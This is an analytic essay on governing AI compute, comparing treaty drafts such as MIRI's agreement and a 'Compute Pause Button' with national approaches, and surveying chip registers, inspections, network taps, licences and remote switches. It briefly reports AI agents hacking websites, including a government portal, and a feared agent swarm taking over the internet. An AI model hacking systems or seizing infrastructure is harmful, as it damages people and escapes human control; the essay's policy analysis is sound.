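*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes making forbidden training runs physically difficult as well as illegal. Its "Compute Pause Button" would combine controls on the chips themselves, tracking of chips from factory to user, and legal limits on production and export. The paper compares these to the legs of a tripod because the system needs all three.

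FLOP caps and offline licensing are especially important controls on chips. A FLOP cap would limit how much computing the hardware could do towards a training run. Offline licensing would require each chip to have a valid licence to keep working, so whoever issued the licences could stop a developer by declining to renew them, without sending anyone to the data centre. Other controls would fix which chips can work together in a cluster.

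Al Ramiah and colleagues compare their approach to enforcement to taxation. Employers withhold income tax before they pay wages, so the tax office does not have to chase most people. A cap or an unrenewed licence would likewise stop a breach before it happened. Regulators would still need to seize illicit chips and fine data centres when someone got round the controls, just as tax offices collect arrears. This is a good answer to the worry about speed, because a chip could be stopped without a Security Council vote. A clause against punishment would also do little to limit a body that could let licences lapse.

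An expert panel would meet regularly to revise the compute threshold, and could lower it whenever a model reached a given test score with less compute than earlier models needed. The white paper concentrates on these mechanisms and does not assume that the political will for them exists, and some of the hardware they require is not ready.

### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues published the most detailed of these proposals in November 2025. It has fifteen articles, each with notes on its purpose and on precedents in arms control. Scher and colleagues offer the proposal's numbers as best guesses.

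The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. That was slightly below the state of the art even in 2025, since DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24. It also bans further training above 10^23 FLOP for models that existed when the agreement came into force. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would first have to hand over its code and give supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. The agreement's staff could make exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

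A second set of rules covers the chips. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. At high efficiency, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so nobody could practically reach the banned level with an undeclared cluster. The limit is about one-sixtieth of the 1,000 chips at which Trager and colleagues would have states license a data centre. Inspectors could not easily enforce a limit this low. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

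Member states would have 120 days to register these clusters and move them into declared facilities, and would update the register at least every 90 days. Every transfer of AI chips would need two weeks' notice and approval. A broken chip would count as working until the staff certified its destruction. Factories would have to stop making AI chips if monitors could not track the output, and members could cap the world's annual production. Members could normally sell chips to each other but not to non-members.

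Companies would still own their chips under this regime. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of small clusters might have to move them into a larger site and use them remotely. Inspectors would monitor the chips continuously, and if they could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. A clause that protected only private ownership would therefore allow almost complete control of the chips.

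A Coalition Technical Body would do the day-to-day work, with divisions for chip tracking, chip use, research and the handling of intelligence. Its research division would classify some AI research as controlled or prohibited, because developers could otherwise use better algorithms to get around the compute limits. Its Director-General could tighten the limits at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless an Executive Council approved it. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China. It would act only by consensus, and either member could veto anything the technical body did.

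If the council found a violation, it could impose extra monitoring, require the offender to give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls "Protective Actions". These include sabotage by cyberattack, seizing chips, and military strikes on data centres. They are a last resort, normally to be used only after trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. A state taking such action would have to name its targets in public, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat was over. It could not annex territory or try to change a regime. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

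A state that wanted to leave the agreement would have to give a year's notice and remove or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. Other states could still attack it if they had credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence.

Baruch tried to abolish the veto over punishment. MIRI's draft keeps the veto but lets individual states use force without asking the council first. This would matter most in a dispute between the United States and China. If China vetoed a surprise inspection of a Chinese data centre, the United States could lawfully bomb the data centre, and the council would review the strike afterwards. The main deterrent against the two strongest members would therefore be the threat of war between them. Acheson said much the same about Baruch's penalties.

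Scher and colleagues reject the claim that so strict a body would have few members. They expect that the United States and China could together bring in nearly everyone else, because only members could keep and buy AI chips. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The plan therefore depends on the two governments, and Scher and colleagues accept that neither was worried enough in 2025 to agree. They sketch a gradual route that begins with hotlines and exchanges of information.

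Their scheme limits the training of new models but mostly lets people keep running old ones. That seemed reasonable in August 2025, when they judged it was not obvious that existing systems could do much to advance superintelligence. If a treaty is delayed until models can carry out a large part of AI research, they write, it would have to control what people run as well as what they train, and that would take more invasive measures. The MIRI Technical Governance Team has since published a report on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI even if they wanted to.

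### What the drafts leave to states

None of these plans gives an international body its own army or police. MAGIC would depend on its members to enforce the ban on other developers and to check on one another. *A Narrow Path* begins with national laws, and in an emergency a cloud company or developer could be called on to shut a model down. One reader worried that a company would hesitate because of the cost, and asked why the regulator should not control the shutdown instead.

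MIRI's draft relies on states more than its long list of powers suggests. National agencies would penalise researchers who broke the rules, with penalties set by national law. Most intelligence about secret projects would come from member states' spy agencies. The technical body would have to pass everything it learned to the United States and China, which would each run their own verification. Scher and colleagues say they centralised only the few functions that need it, such as keeping the limits clear and up to date.

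Strong controls are even possible with hardly any international body. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes Plan A, a proposed deal between the United States and China that would slow AI progress so that superintelligence arrives around 2040. Each country would hold kill switches for computing capacity that the other built after the deal, and would use them if the deal broke down. According to *Introducing Plan A*, auditors from each side would watch the other's data centres and chip factories, and the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were at sites open to audit.

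Even accounting for 98.5% of chips may not be enough to enforce a strict limit. If a country had a million H100-class chips, the missing 1.5% would be 15,000 chips, enough to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about two days. Plan A does not depend on a threshold that low, but MIRI's draft does, which is why it proposes counting chips down to clusters of 16.

### Answers on the abuse of power

A body that can switch off the world's computers is itself dangerous. The proponents of MAGIC reply that the alternative is a race between a few companies that answer to nobody. *Taking control* says the consortium would give the world "democratic oversight" of the most powerful systems, and Hausenloy and colleagues would open membership to every country. But for security reasons they would let far fewer countries take part in the most advanced research, and oversight by people who cannot see the work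 would be weak.

*A Narrow Path* aims for a response that countries coordinate among themselves, because it would be dangerous for one power to impose its will. The tribunal it proposes would add a check that both MAGIC and MIRI's draft lack.

Scher and colleagues concede that a government could misuse centralised chips, monitored training runs and lists of researchers. They argue that the present course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence would give perhaps one to ten people unrivalled power. They suggest multilateral control, narrowly defined authority and openness as safeguards.

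Their comparison is weaker than it looks because it assumes that someone could build a superintelligence that obeys its owner, which they elsewhere think unlikely with present methods. It also barely covers abuse by the two countries in charge. The council can amend the agreement by consensus, so the United States and China could rewrite it for everyone else, whose only formal right is to make recommendations. A smaller country that signed would be trusting the two powers to keep disagreeing about most things and agree only about superintelligence.

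Content is the one subject on which advocates of wide and narrow mandates hardly differ. These plans would test models for dangerous abilities, but none aims to regulate opinions.

| Proposal | Control of private compute | Direction of research | Enforcement | Content regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | Yes; no outside runs above the threshold, though states apply the ban | Yes; a monopoly on advanced work | No; members enforce the ban and withhold chips | Not among its tasks |
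| *A Narrow Path* | Yes; treaty limits, which national regulators help to apply | Yes; a ban on AI that improves AI, and a joint laboratory | Partly; a tribunal, with much left to states | Not among its tasks |
| Pause button (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | Yes; caps and licences built into chips | Only indirectly, by limiting the size of runs | Yes; regulators seize chips and impose fines | Not among its tasks |
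| MIRI's draft (Scher and colleagues) | Yes; bans, approvals and forced shutdowns, with ownership left private | Yes; it prohibits some research, and states police the ban | Partly; the council can demand hardware and call for sanctions, and states may use force | Not among its tasks |

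## The case for leaving compute to national governments

Almost every proposal for an international body depends on the United States, whose government rejects any such body, however limited its powers. It objects mainly to who would govern. Some others who favour national law want it to be strict enough to stop a training run. Researchers concerned with developing countries worry instead that a few countries with chips would end up governing everyone else.

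### The American position

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to control AI centrally, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* reports that other Council members disagreed among themselves about whether to centralise governance or leave it to national frameworks. Kratsios repeated the rejection at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

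The US government considers the UN the wrong venue and wants countries to keep control of their own AI policies while working with like-minded partners, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. One argument for national control is accountability, since American voters can remove a government whose AI policy they dislike but could not remove the director of an international agency. This is a serious objection to a body that issues licences or orders, but a weaker one to a body that only keeps a register.

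Another part of the case concerns innovation. In New Delhi, Kratsios said AI could not bring a better future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that he had earlier called existential risk an "ideological fixation". Someone who believes the worst dangers are imaginary will naturally see almost no benefit in a new body. But the leaders of several top AI companies now take those dangers seriously enough to ask for limits on their own work, so the argument depends on a judgement about risk that much of the industry no longer shares.

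President Trump's main concern is competition. In November 2026 he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026). The same report says he has repeatedly warned that international governance could hold America back in its race with China. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) gives the word as "robust" rather than "globalist". The wording matters because a government that opposes only globalist rules might still pass strict laws at home.

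Fear of falling behind is a good reason to refuse limits that bind only the United States, but a weaker reason to refuse limits that bind China equally, unless China could cheat without anyone noticing. The competition argument therefore depends partly on whether China's compliance can be verified.

### Amodei's plan and Sacks's reply

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, shares the worry about China but wants much stricter national law. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify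 compliance.

The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), turns the first two steps into an outline for American legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on the use of AI to build better AI, and control over the pace of the frontier as a whole. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. Anthropic's earlier framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, had asked for government power to block or deter dangerous deployments. A power to block training goes further, because it covers what a developer may do with its own chips before there is a product.

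Amodei's plan would thus give the US government much of the control over private compute that some advocates of a wide mandate would give an international body. He opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian countries might then build powerful AI first. He would keep export controls on China while seeking its cooperation on safety. Passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* show that he wants US federal law to set a minimum that individual states could exceed. Jurisdictional certification applies a similar idea between countries.

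David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company is asking for rules that it can afford and its smaller competitors cannot. Sacks argues that audits and assessments are fixed costs, which a big laboratory with a single family of models can absorb. Businesses that make many small custom models would have to pay them repeatedly.

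A hypothetical example shows when he would be right. Suppose the checks cost $10 million per model. They would add 1% to the cost of a model that took $1 billion to build, but would cost five times as much as a $2 million custom model. A high compute threshold would exempt the custom model, which answers most of the objection. It would do less to help a young company trying to build its first frontier model. It would also exempt small models that people can download and strip of their safeguards, which VandeHei and Allen point out safety advocates have long warned about.

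Sacks would rather rely on product liability to keep the industry in check, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Companies that had to pay for the harm they cause would have a reason to avoid it, and no official would have to approve their work in advance. Europe's strict liability rules for products start on 9 December 2026. Liability works well for harms that a court can trace to a company and that the company can afford to pay for. It deters much less when the possible damage exceeds the company's assets, because bankruptcy limits what the company can lose. Amodei would keep liability and add regulation.

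Critics of the industry also distrust Amodei's role. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself and notes that Anthropic is winning that race. Karpf and Sacks both distrust rules written by a market leader, but Sacks concludes that the government should do less, while Karpf wants public regulation that leaves the companies with less power. Their shared distrust is not enough to decide which level of government should write the rules.

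### Countries without chips

Leaving compute to national governments gives nations very unequal powers. According to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026), almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. A state can inspect or license the data centres on its territory, but most states have few or none worth inspecting. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins) examines how this geography affects who can use compute to govern AI.

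*Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?*, published by the South African Institute of International Affairs, argues that when countries rent computing from abroad, the power to set prices, decide what may run and cut off access lies wherever the compute is. Three American companies control close to two-thirds of the cloud market, and fewer than one in ten frameworks for AI governance come from the Global South. The United States refuses international control over its own compute but has recently tried to control whom other countries can serve with theirs. Days before Trump spoke in Shenzhen, it moved to restrict several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips, Business Standard reports.

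IT for Change, an Indian organisation that works on technology and social justice, objects to this kind of dependence. A policy brief published by T20 Brasil, part of a network of think tanks that advises the G20, recommends that G20 countries agree on open approaches to compute and rule out remote control of hardware without consensus. The aim is to let every country build its own strong AI economy.

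This objection applies to both international and national control. A world body run by the main chip-producing countries could turn their advantage into law, but without any agreement those countries can use export controls and remote switches as they please. The brief therefore calls for an international rule that limits powerful states as well as any future institution. If consensus requires every state to agree, the rule would also give each one a veto over the chip-based controls that some safety proposals rely on.

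Developing countries want different things, and a report from Fudan University in Shanghai divides them into four types. Most African Union members put development first, while the South-East Asian countries of ASEAN try to balance rules. India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia want to shape their own technological sovereignty, and countries of the fourth type attach themselves to an outside system. A register that helped poor countries argue for a fairer share of compute might appeal to the countries that put development first, but much less to those that want technological sovereignty.

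China presents itself as the champion of countries that others leave out. In Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Beijing said the organisation was meant to share technology, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and align rules and technical standards. None of those purposes requires anyone to inspect a Chinese data centre or approve a Chinese training run, so China can support the organisation without accepting limits on its own compute.

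At the Shenzhen meeting, President Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The two governments do differ, but less than these statements suggest, since neither joined the September 2026 call for tighter control of advanced AI.

### Supply-chain pacts and bilateral talks

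Governments that reject a world body still cooperate with chosen partners. Pax Silica, an American initiative that began in December 2025, brings together countries including Japan, South Korea and Singapore to secure what AI depends on, from minerals to chips and data centres. The pact covers supply and investment, and does not limit what anyone may train. CSIS explains that the American government also encourages other countries to build what Kratsios calls "sovereign AI ecosystems" on American technology. A country with such an ecosystem could write its own rules but would depend on American suppliers.

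*The Compute Coalition* makes a fuller case for a partnership of democracies. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argue that the countries that host the largest data centres will shape how people use AI and what values it contains, and that authoritarian governments are more likely to hide failures. They want democracies to combine their land, power, capital and supply chains because none can build everything alone. The proposal would increase the compute under friendly governments and make it easier for those governments to regulate together later. It would not by itself slow a dangerous project in a member country, and it would leave China outside.

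The United States and China have begun to talk directly about AI. During Xi's state visit in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and to open a channel for incidents. According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the White House fact sheet does not define an incident, although American officials had earlier proposed alerts for those that threaten national security. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that both governments planned a round of talks for November.

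The American government set a limit even here. Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. A hotline has an advantage over a large institution because two governments can set it up quickly and use it in a crisis. But it works only if the government concerned knows about an incident and chooses to report it, and the agreement gives neither side a right to check on the other.

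### What governments have proposed

The UN's scientific panel on AI released a preliminary report in July 2026, in Geneva at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual UN forum (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*). At the same meeting, Secretary-General Guterres announced a child safety pledge, a network for building expertise, a Global Fund for AI and an initiative on environmental transparency. These institutions collect evidence and bring governments together, but they do not cover military AI and cannot tell a company what to do with its chips.

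Speakers at the General Assembly in September 2026 called for more international regulation of AI. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested exploring a UN framework convention (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). He thought it was too late for a halt, but wanted an institution with some of the functions of the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards, and the IAEA. Turkey's President Erdogan called for a common legal framework. A candidate to succeed Guterres wanted AI to be regulated much like nuclear weapons (Digital Journal, 2026, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*).

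The table sorts the main initiatives by the powers they involve.

| Initiative | Power it involves | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| US-China incident channel | Exchange of information | Agreed in September 2026 |
| US-China dialogue | None; the two sides exchange views | Agreed in September 2026 |
| UN scientific panel | Collects and assesses evidence | Preliminary report in July 2026 |
| UN Global Dialogue | None; a forum for governments | Met in Geneva in July 2026 |
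| China's cooperation organisation | Shares technology and aligns standards | Launched in July 2026 |
| Framework convention (Singapore) | Sets standards, and might verify if it follows the IAEA | An idea for governments to explore |
| Declaration led by Finland and Norway | Binding oversight of frontier models, with the means left open | Over 20 countries and the EU signed |
| Global pact (British Prime Minister Andy Burnham) | Not yet specific; humans must always control AI | A call that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed |

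Current initiatives use only the mildest powers. The declaration led by Finland and Norway goes furthest, because binding oversight could eventually include inspections or licences, but its signatories asked UN members only to consider a new body.

American officials have some reason to fear that a modest agreement will grow. A framework convention sets out principles and institutions, and leaves members to negotiate firmer duties later. The climate convention of 1992 led to binding emissions targets in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. But the United States never ratified the protocol, so the targets never bound it. A government that joins a framework convention can face pressure to accept later obligations, but it keeps the right to refuse them.

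### Risks and races across borders

The main objection to leaving compute to national governments is that AI can do harm far from the government that regulates it. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told the Security Council in 2025 that the problem was not "confined to a single nation's border", according to the UN transcript *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). Hürriyet Daily News reports that OpenAI's agents have since hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal. Australia has no publicly known large concentration of AI chips in operation, so its inspectors would have had nothing relevant to inspect even under a strict Australian law on compute.

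Amodei fears that a worse incident could happen within six to twelve months, with a similar swarm of agents taking over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. American law could make such an accident less likely for everyone, but foreigners would have no say in how strict that law was. The US-China channel also excludes third countries. Axios (2025) warned that the United States might stay out of any global agreement on responding to AI disasters.

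Defenders of national control can answer that American law would cover more of the relevant compute than a treaty without America. If a national law halved the risk from the 71% of AI compute that five American companies own, and risk were spread evenly across compute, total risk would fall by about 35%. That is close to the 36% reduction from the hypothetical wide body with few members, before any work moves abroad. This is the best practical argument for starting with national law, but it assumes that the law exists. VandeHei and Allen found no new laws or real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

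Governments that pass their own compute laws also risk losing investment to other countries. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. In their ranking of countries for data centres, that delay would drop the United States from the top group to fifth, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. Their model covers permits and electricity, not safety checks on training. But a safety rule that held up construction for a year would cost the builder just as much, so every government that wants data centres has a reason not to impose one alone.

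A speed limit on one country's developers can also use up that country's lead. MIRI's researchers put the American lead at about six months in 2025. If progress stopped completely during each 90-day wait in Amodei's plan, two waits would use up that lead, or three if each lasted 60 days. The actual loss would be smaller, because developers could do other work while they waited and export controls would slow their Chinese rivals. Amodei thinks the American lead is large enough to allow for reasonable precautions. If he is wrong, the United States could keep the speed limit only by persuading China to adopt one too, and each government would then need a way to check the other's data centres.

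## Which computers the body may see, and which it may control

Somebody must be able to stop a forbidden training run, but this can be the company that operates the data centre or the government with authority over it, rather than the international body. A rule against the body controlling private compute therefore weakens enforcement only slightly if the body can see enough to detect such a run and the company or government stops it in time, but seriously if either condition fails.

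### Who owns the chips and where they are

Ownership of AI compute is becoming more concentrated. The five largest owners held 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Google alone holds about a quarter, according to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the share of the most powerful machines owned by governments and universities shrank as companies expanded.

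The chips are also concentrated in two countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. The two governments therefore have legal authority over roughly four-fifths of that compute.

Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that more than 60 very large data centres were running or under construction in July 2026. Together they have the capacity of about 12 million H100s, an average of 200,000 each. China has three of the top 60. An inspectorate could easily cover 60 sites, but their capacity equals only about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. If the other 73% were in sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents, inspectors would have more than 3,000 other sites to visit.

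### Registers and provider reports

A register of chips is the least demanding option for owners. In one detailed proposal, it would be kept by a non-profit called OHGOOD, the Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database (GPUs are the chips most used for AI). Manufacturers would send OHGOOD an identifier for each new chip. Buyers would confirm every sale, because a seller could otherwise report a false sale and keep the chip. Cloud companies would record who rents their chips, and owners would report lost or destroyed chips.

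OHGOOD could also charge the manufacturer a deposit of, say, 5% of a chip's price and return it to the chip's current owner over five years, which is $400 a year on a $40,000 chip. That is too little to deter a smuggler, but an unclaimed deposit would give investigators a reason to look for the chip. A front company could keep collecting the payments, so catching one would require random checks.

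Smuggling gives some idea of how much a register might miss. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 despite American export controls, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's stock and would fill twenty clusters, each able to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in ninety days. Trade records can expose part of the traffic. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports.

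In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the computer scientist Samar Ansari rates twenty mechanisms as deployable now, near-term (needing engineering but no fundamental research), in need of research and development, or speculative. Ansari rates chip registers and software checks on a chip's location as near-term. In a location check, a server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond can be at most 150 kilometres away. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem further away than it is.

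The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require companies to establish where advanced chips are through such signals, inspections or their own attestations. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking rules "potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Nvidia's representatives privately told Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, that the company could comply.

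Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own their chips, so a register also needs information from cloud providers. Providers already record chip-hours, power use and network traffic for billing. At the speed assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, so a provider could alert a regulator when a customer passed 7 million, about a tenth of that. Ansari rates using these records as deployable now, and checking customers' identities as near-term.

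Customers could try to avoid the alert by splitting a run between providers. The training of BLOOM, an open model released in 2022, took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and one analysis found that its developers could in theory have disguised it as 58 jobs of 10^22 FLOP each. Providers would have to compare records to notice the split, and an international body could arrange that comparison without controlling any chips. But a company that trains in its own data centres has no outside provider to report on it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) concludes that self-reporting does not replace external oversight.

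### Inspectors and network taps

Inspectors can check that declared chips exist and are where their owner says they are. Ansari considers physical inspection ready to use now, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a cheaper substitute, a live video tour in which a remote auditor directs the camera. Export officials could use such tours immediately, and the experience would help prepare for a later AI agreement.

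Undeclared data centres call for different methods. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten techniques by the access they need, and some require little or no cooperation from the suspected country. Infrared images, for example, can show the heat from a hidden site. But power use and heat alone are not enough to tell AI training from a climate simulation.

Counting chips does not show what they are computing either. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes to find out with network taps, which copy the data passing between machines. The equipment would turn each record into a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data, and the owner would commit to these hashes at the time. Later, the checkers would choose records at random and examine them in a sealed facility with no outside connections. They could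 test whether the cluster was training a model or running one, or whether it ran only approved models. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a way to collect such evidence without a processor that both sides trust.

Random sampling keeps the work manageable. If a fraction *f* of the records is false and the checkers examine *n* of them, then

chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − f)^n.

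If 1% of the records are false, checking 300 samples gives a 95% chance of catching the owner, whether the cluster produced a million records or a billion. This calculation covers only clusters with taps. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that violators might instead use small secret data centres, so good monitoring of declared chips still depends on a good register.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. This conclusion rests on pessimistic assumptions, including that developers could train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. In one of the paper's schemes, special hardware monitors each data centre, and the evidence is analysed in a shared data centre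 that both sides have checked. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how the two countries could turn general goals into claims that each could check. It discusses verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and finds that the methods vary in maturity.

### Meters, licences and switches

A meter built into the chip would count operations without an inspector having to visit the building. H100s already have performance counters, but their owners can access these through the chip's internal software. Stronger designs would spread thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip or put a separate monitoring processor in a tamper-proof case. In one design, 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100, but nobody has yet built a working version and tested it by attacking it. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take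 18 months to four years, and that the chips would then need another four years to become widespread enough.

Rapid growth could shorten the second stage. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity installed each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued, chips made before meters became compulsory would make up about 40% of the world's capacity after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three. But those chips would still work. Chips equivalent to 20 million H100s were sold without such meters by the end of 2025, and a small fraction of them would be enough for a large secret training run.

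A meter only gives the body information, whereas a licence that expires, as in the pause-button proposal, also gives it control. In one scheme, an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its normal performance. A monthly licence might expire too late to stop a forbidden run, since an average site among the 60 largest could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks. A licence that allowed a set number of operations instead of days would solve the timing problem, but it would not distinguish a forbidden run from lawful work of the same size.

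Remote disabling could take effect before a licence expires. Ansari thinks the technology needs research and considers political acceptance speculative. Cloud companies can already stop many training runs by suspending a customer's account, but giving that power to an international body would be difficult.

The body can fully control computers it owns without any new kind of chip. By owning just one data centre, it could analyse evidence from everyone else's there, as the scheme from Harack and colleagues requires. An exclusion clause should therefore bar the body from controlling other owners' chips, but not from owning chips itself.

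| Mechanism | What it reveals or prevents | What it asks of the owner | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | Reveals who owns the chips and where they are | Report purchases, sales and losses | Near-term |
| Provider reports | Reveal who uses enough compute for a large run | Identify customers and share usage records | Records now; identity checks near-term |
| On-site inspection | Reveals whether declared chips are present | Admit inspectors | Now |
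| Network taps | Reveal what a cluster is doing | Install devices, keep records and open samples | Probably within five years, with serious effort |
| Meter on the chip | Reveals how much computing a chip has done | Use chips with meters | Needs research and development |
| Expiring licence | Stops or slows a chip after its allowance runs out | Obtain regular renewals | Needs research and development |
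| Remote disabling | Stops a chip on command | Accept an outside switch | Needs research; politically speculative |
| Ownership by the body | Prevents any use the body does not allow | Sell or contribute chips | No new chip technology needed |

### What the body can do by looking

The body can achieve many goals by seeing computers without controlling them. With enough visibility, it can measure how concentrated compute is, warn governments about undeclared clusters, and confirm that a country is keeping its companies below an agreed cap. Confirming that caps are kept may be the most valuable of these, since rivals may refuse limits they cannot check. Harack and colleagues point out that new ways of verifying missiles helped make arms control treaties possible near the end of the Cold War.

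The body needs control over computers to ration chips and to stop a run that nobody else will stop. Giving it an off switch adds little if the national government is willing and able to act, because that government can send police to the data centre or order the operator to shut it down. The switch matters if the government is slow or is itself behind the violation.

But a hostile government is also the opponent most likely to defeat the switch. Ansari thinks a state laboratory could physically edit the circuits of individual chips, but that doing this to thousands would be impractical. Tampering with the chips' design or manufacture would be a more serious threat, because one hidden change could affect a whole production run. A government could also refuse to buy chips with switches. That would put China at a large disadvantage now, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as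 much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, but the disadvantage will shrink if Chinese production catches up.

Mistakes are also easier to correct when the body can monitor computers but not control them. Ansari reports that software identified AI training with 95% accuracy from data such as power use and network traffic, under cooperative conditions. Suppose a similar test checked 1,000 clusters, ten of which had forbidden runs, and was right 95% of the time both for those ten and for the rest. It would flag nine or ten clusters with forbidden runs and about fifty without. Inspectors could visit all sixty or so, but an automatic switch would shut down the fifty lawful ones too.

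A 100-megawatt data centre with Nvidia's Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month, or more than $6 million a day, according to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy. If all fifty were that size and stood idle for three days, together they would lose about $1 billion in sales.

### What control would cost

Inspection can endanger companies' trade secrets more than control does. A chip with a built-in limit could enforce the limit without sending anyone a record of its work, whereas a network tap collects sensitive data even if few people ever see it. Cryptography could protect some of that data. An article in Lawfare describes techniques that let one party run an agreed program on private data and prove the result to another party without revealing anything else. But the protected computing built into current AI chips does not yet work across many chips at once, and frontier training uses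 thousands.

Attackers would target the control system. Someone who stole the secret key that signs licences could unlock forbidden chips, and someone who disrupted the licensing service could stop lawful ones from working. An update could not always fix a key theft, because some designs build the matching public key permanently into the hardware. Attackers repeatedly broke Intel's secure enclaves, an earlier attempt to protect computations from a machine's own operator. Ansari therefore recommends chips that show evidence of tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, rather than chips promised to be tamper-proof.

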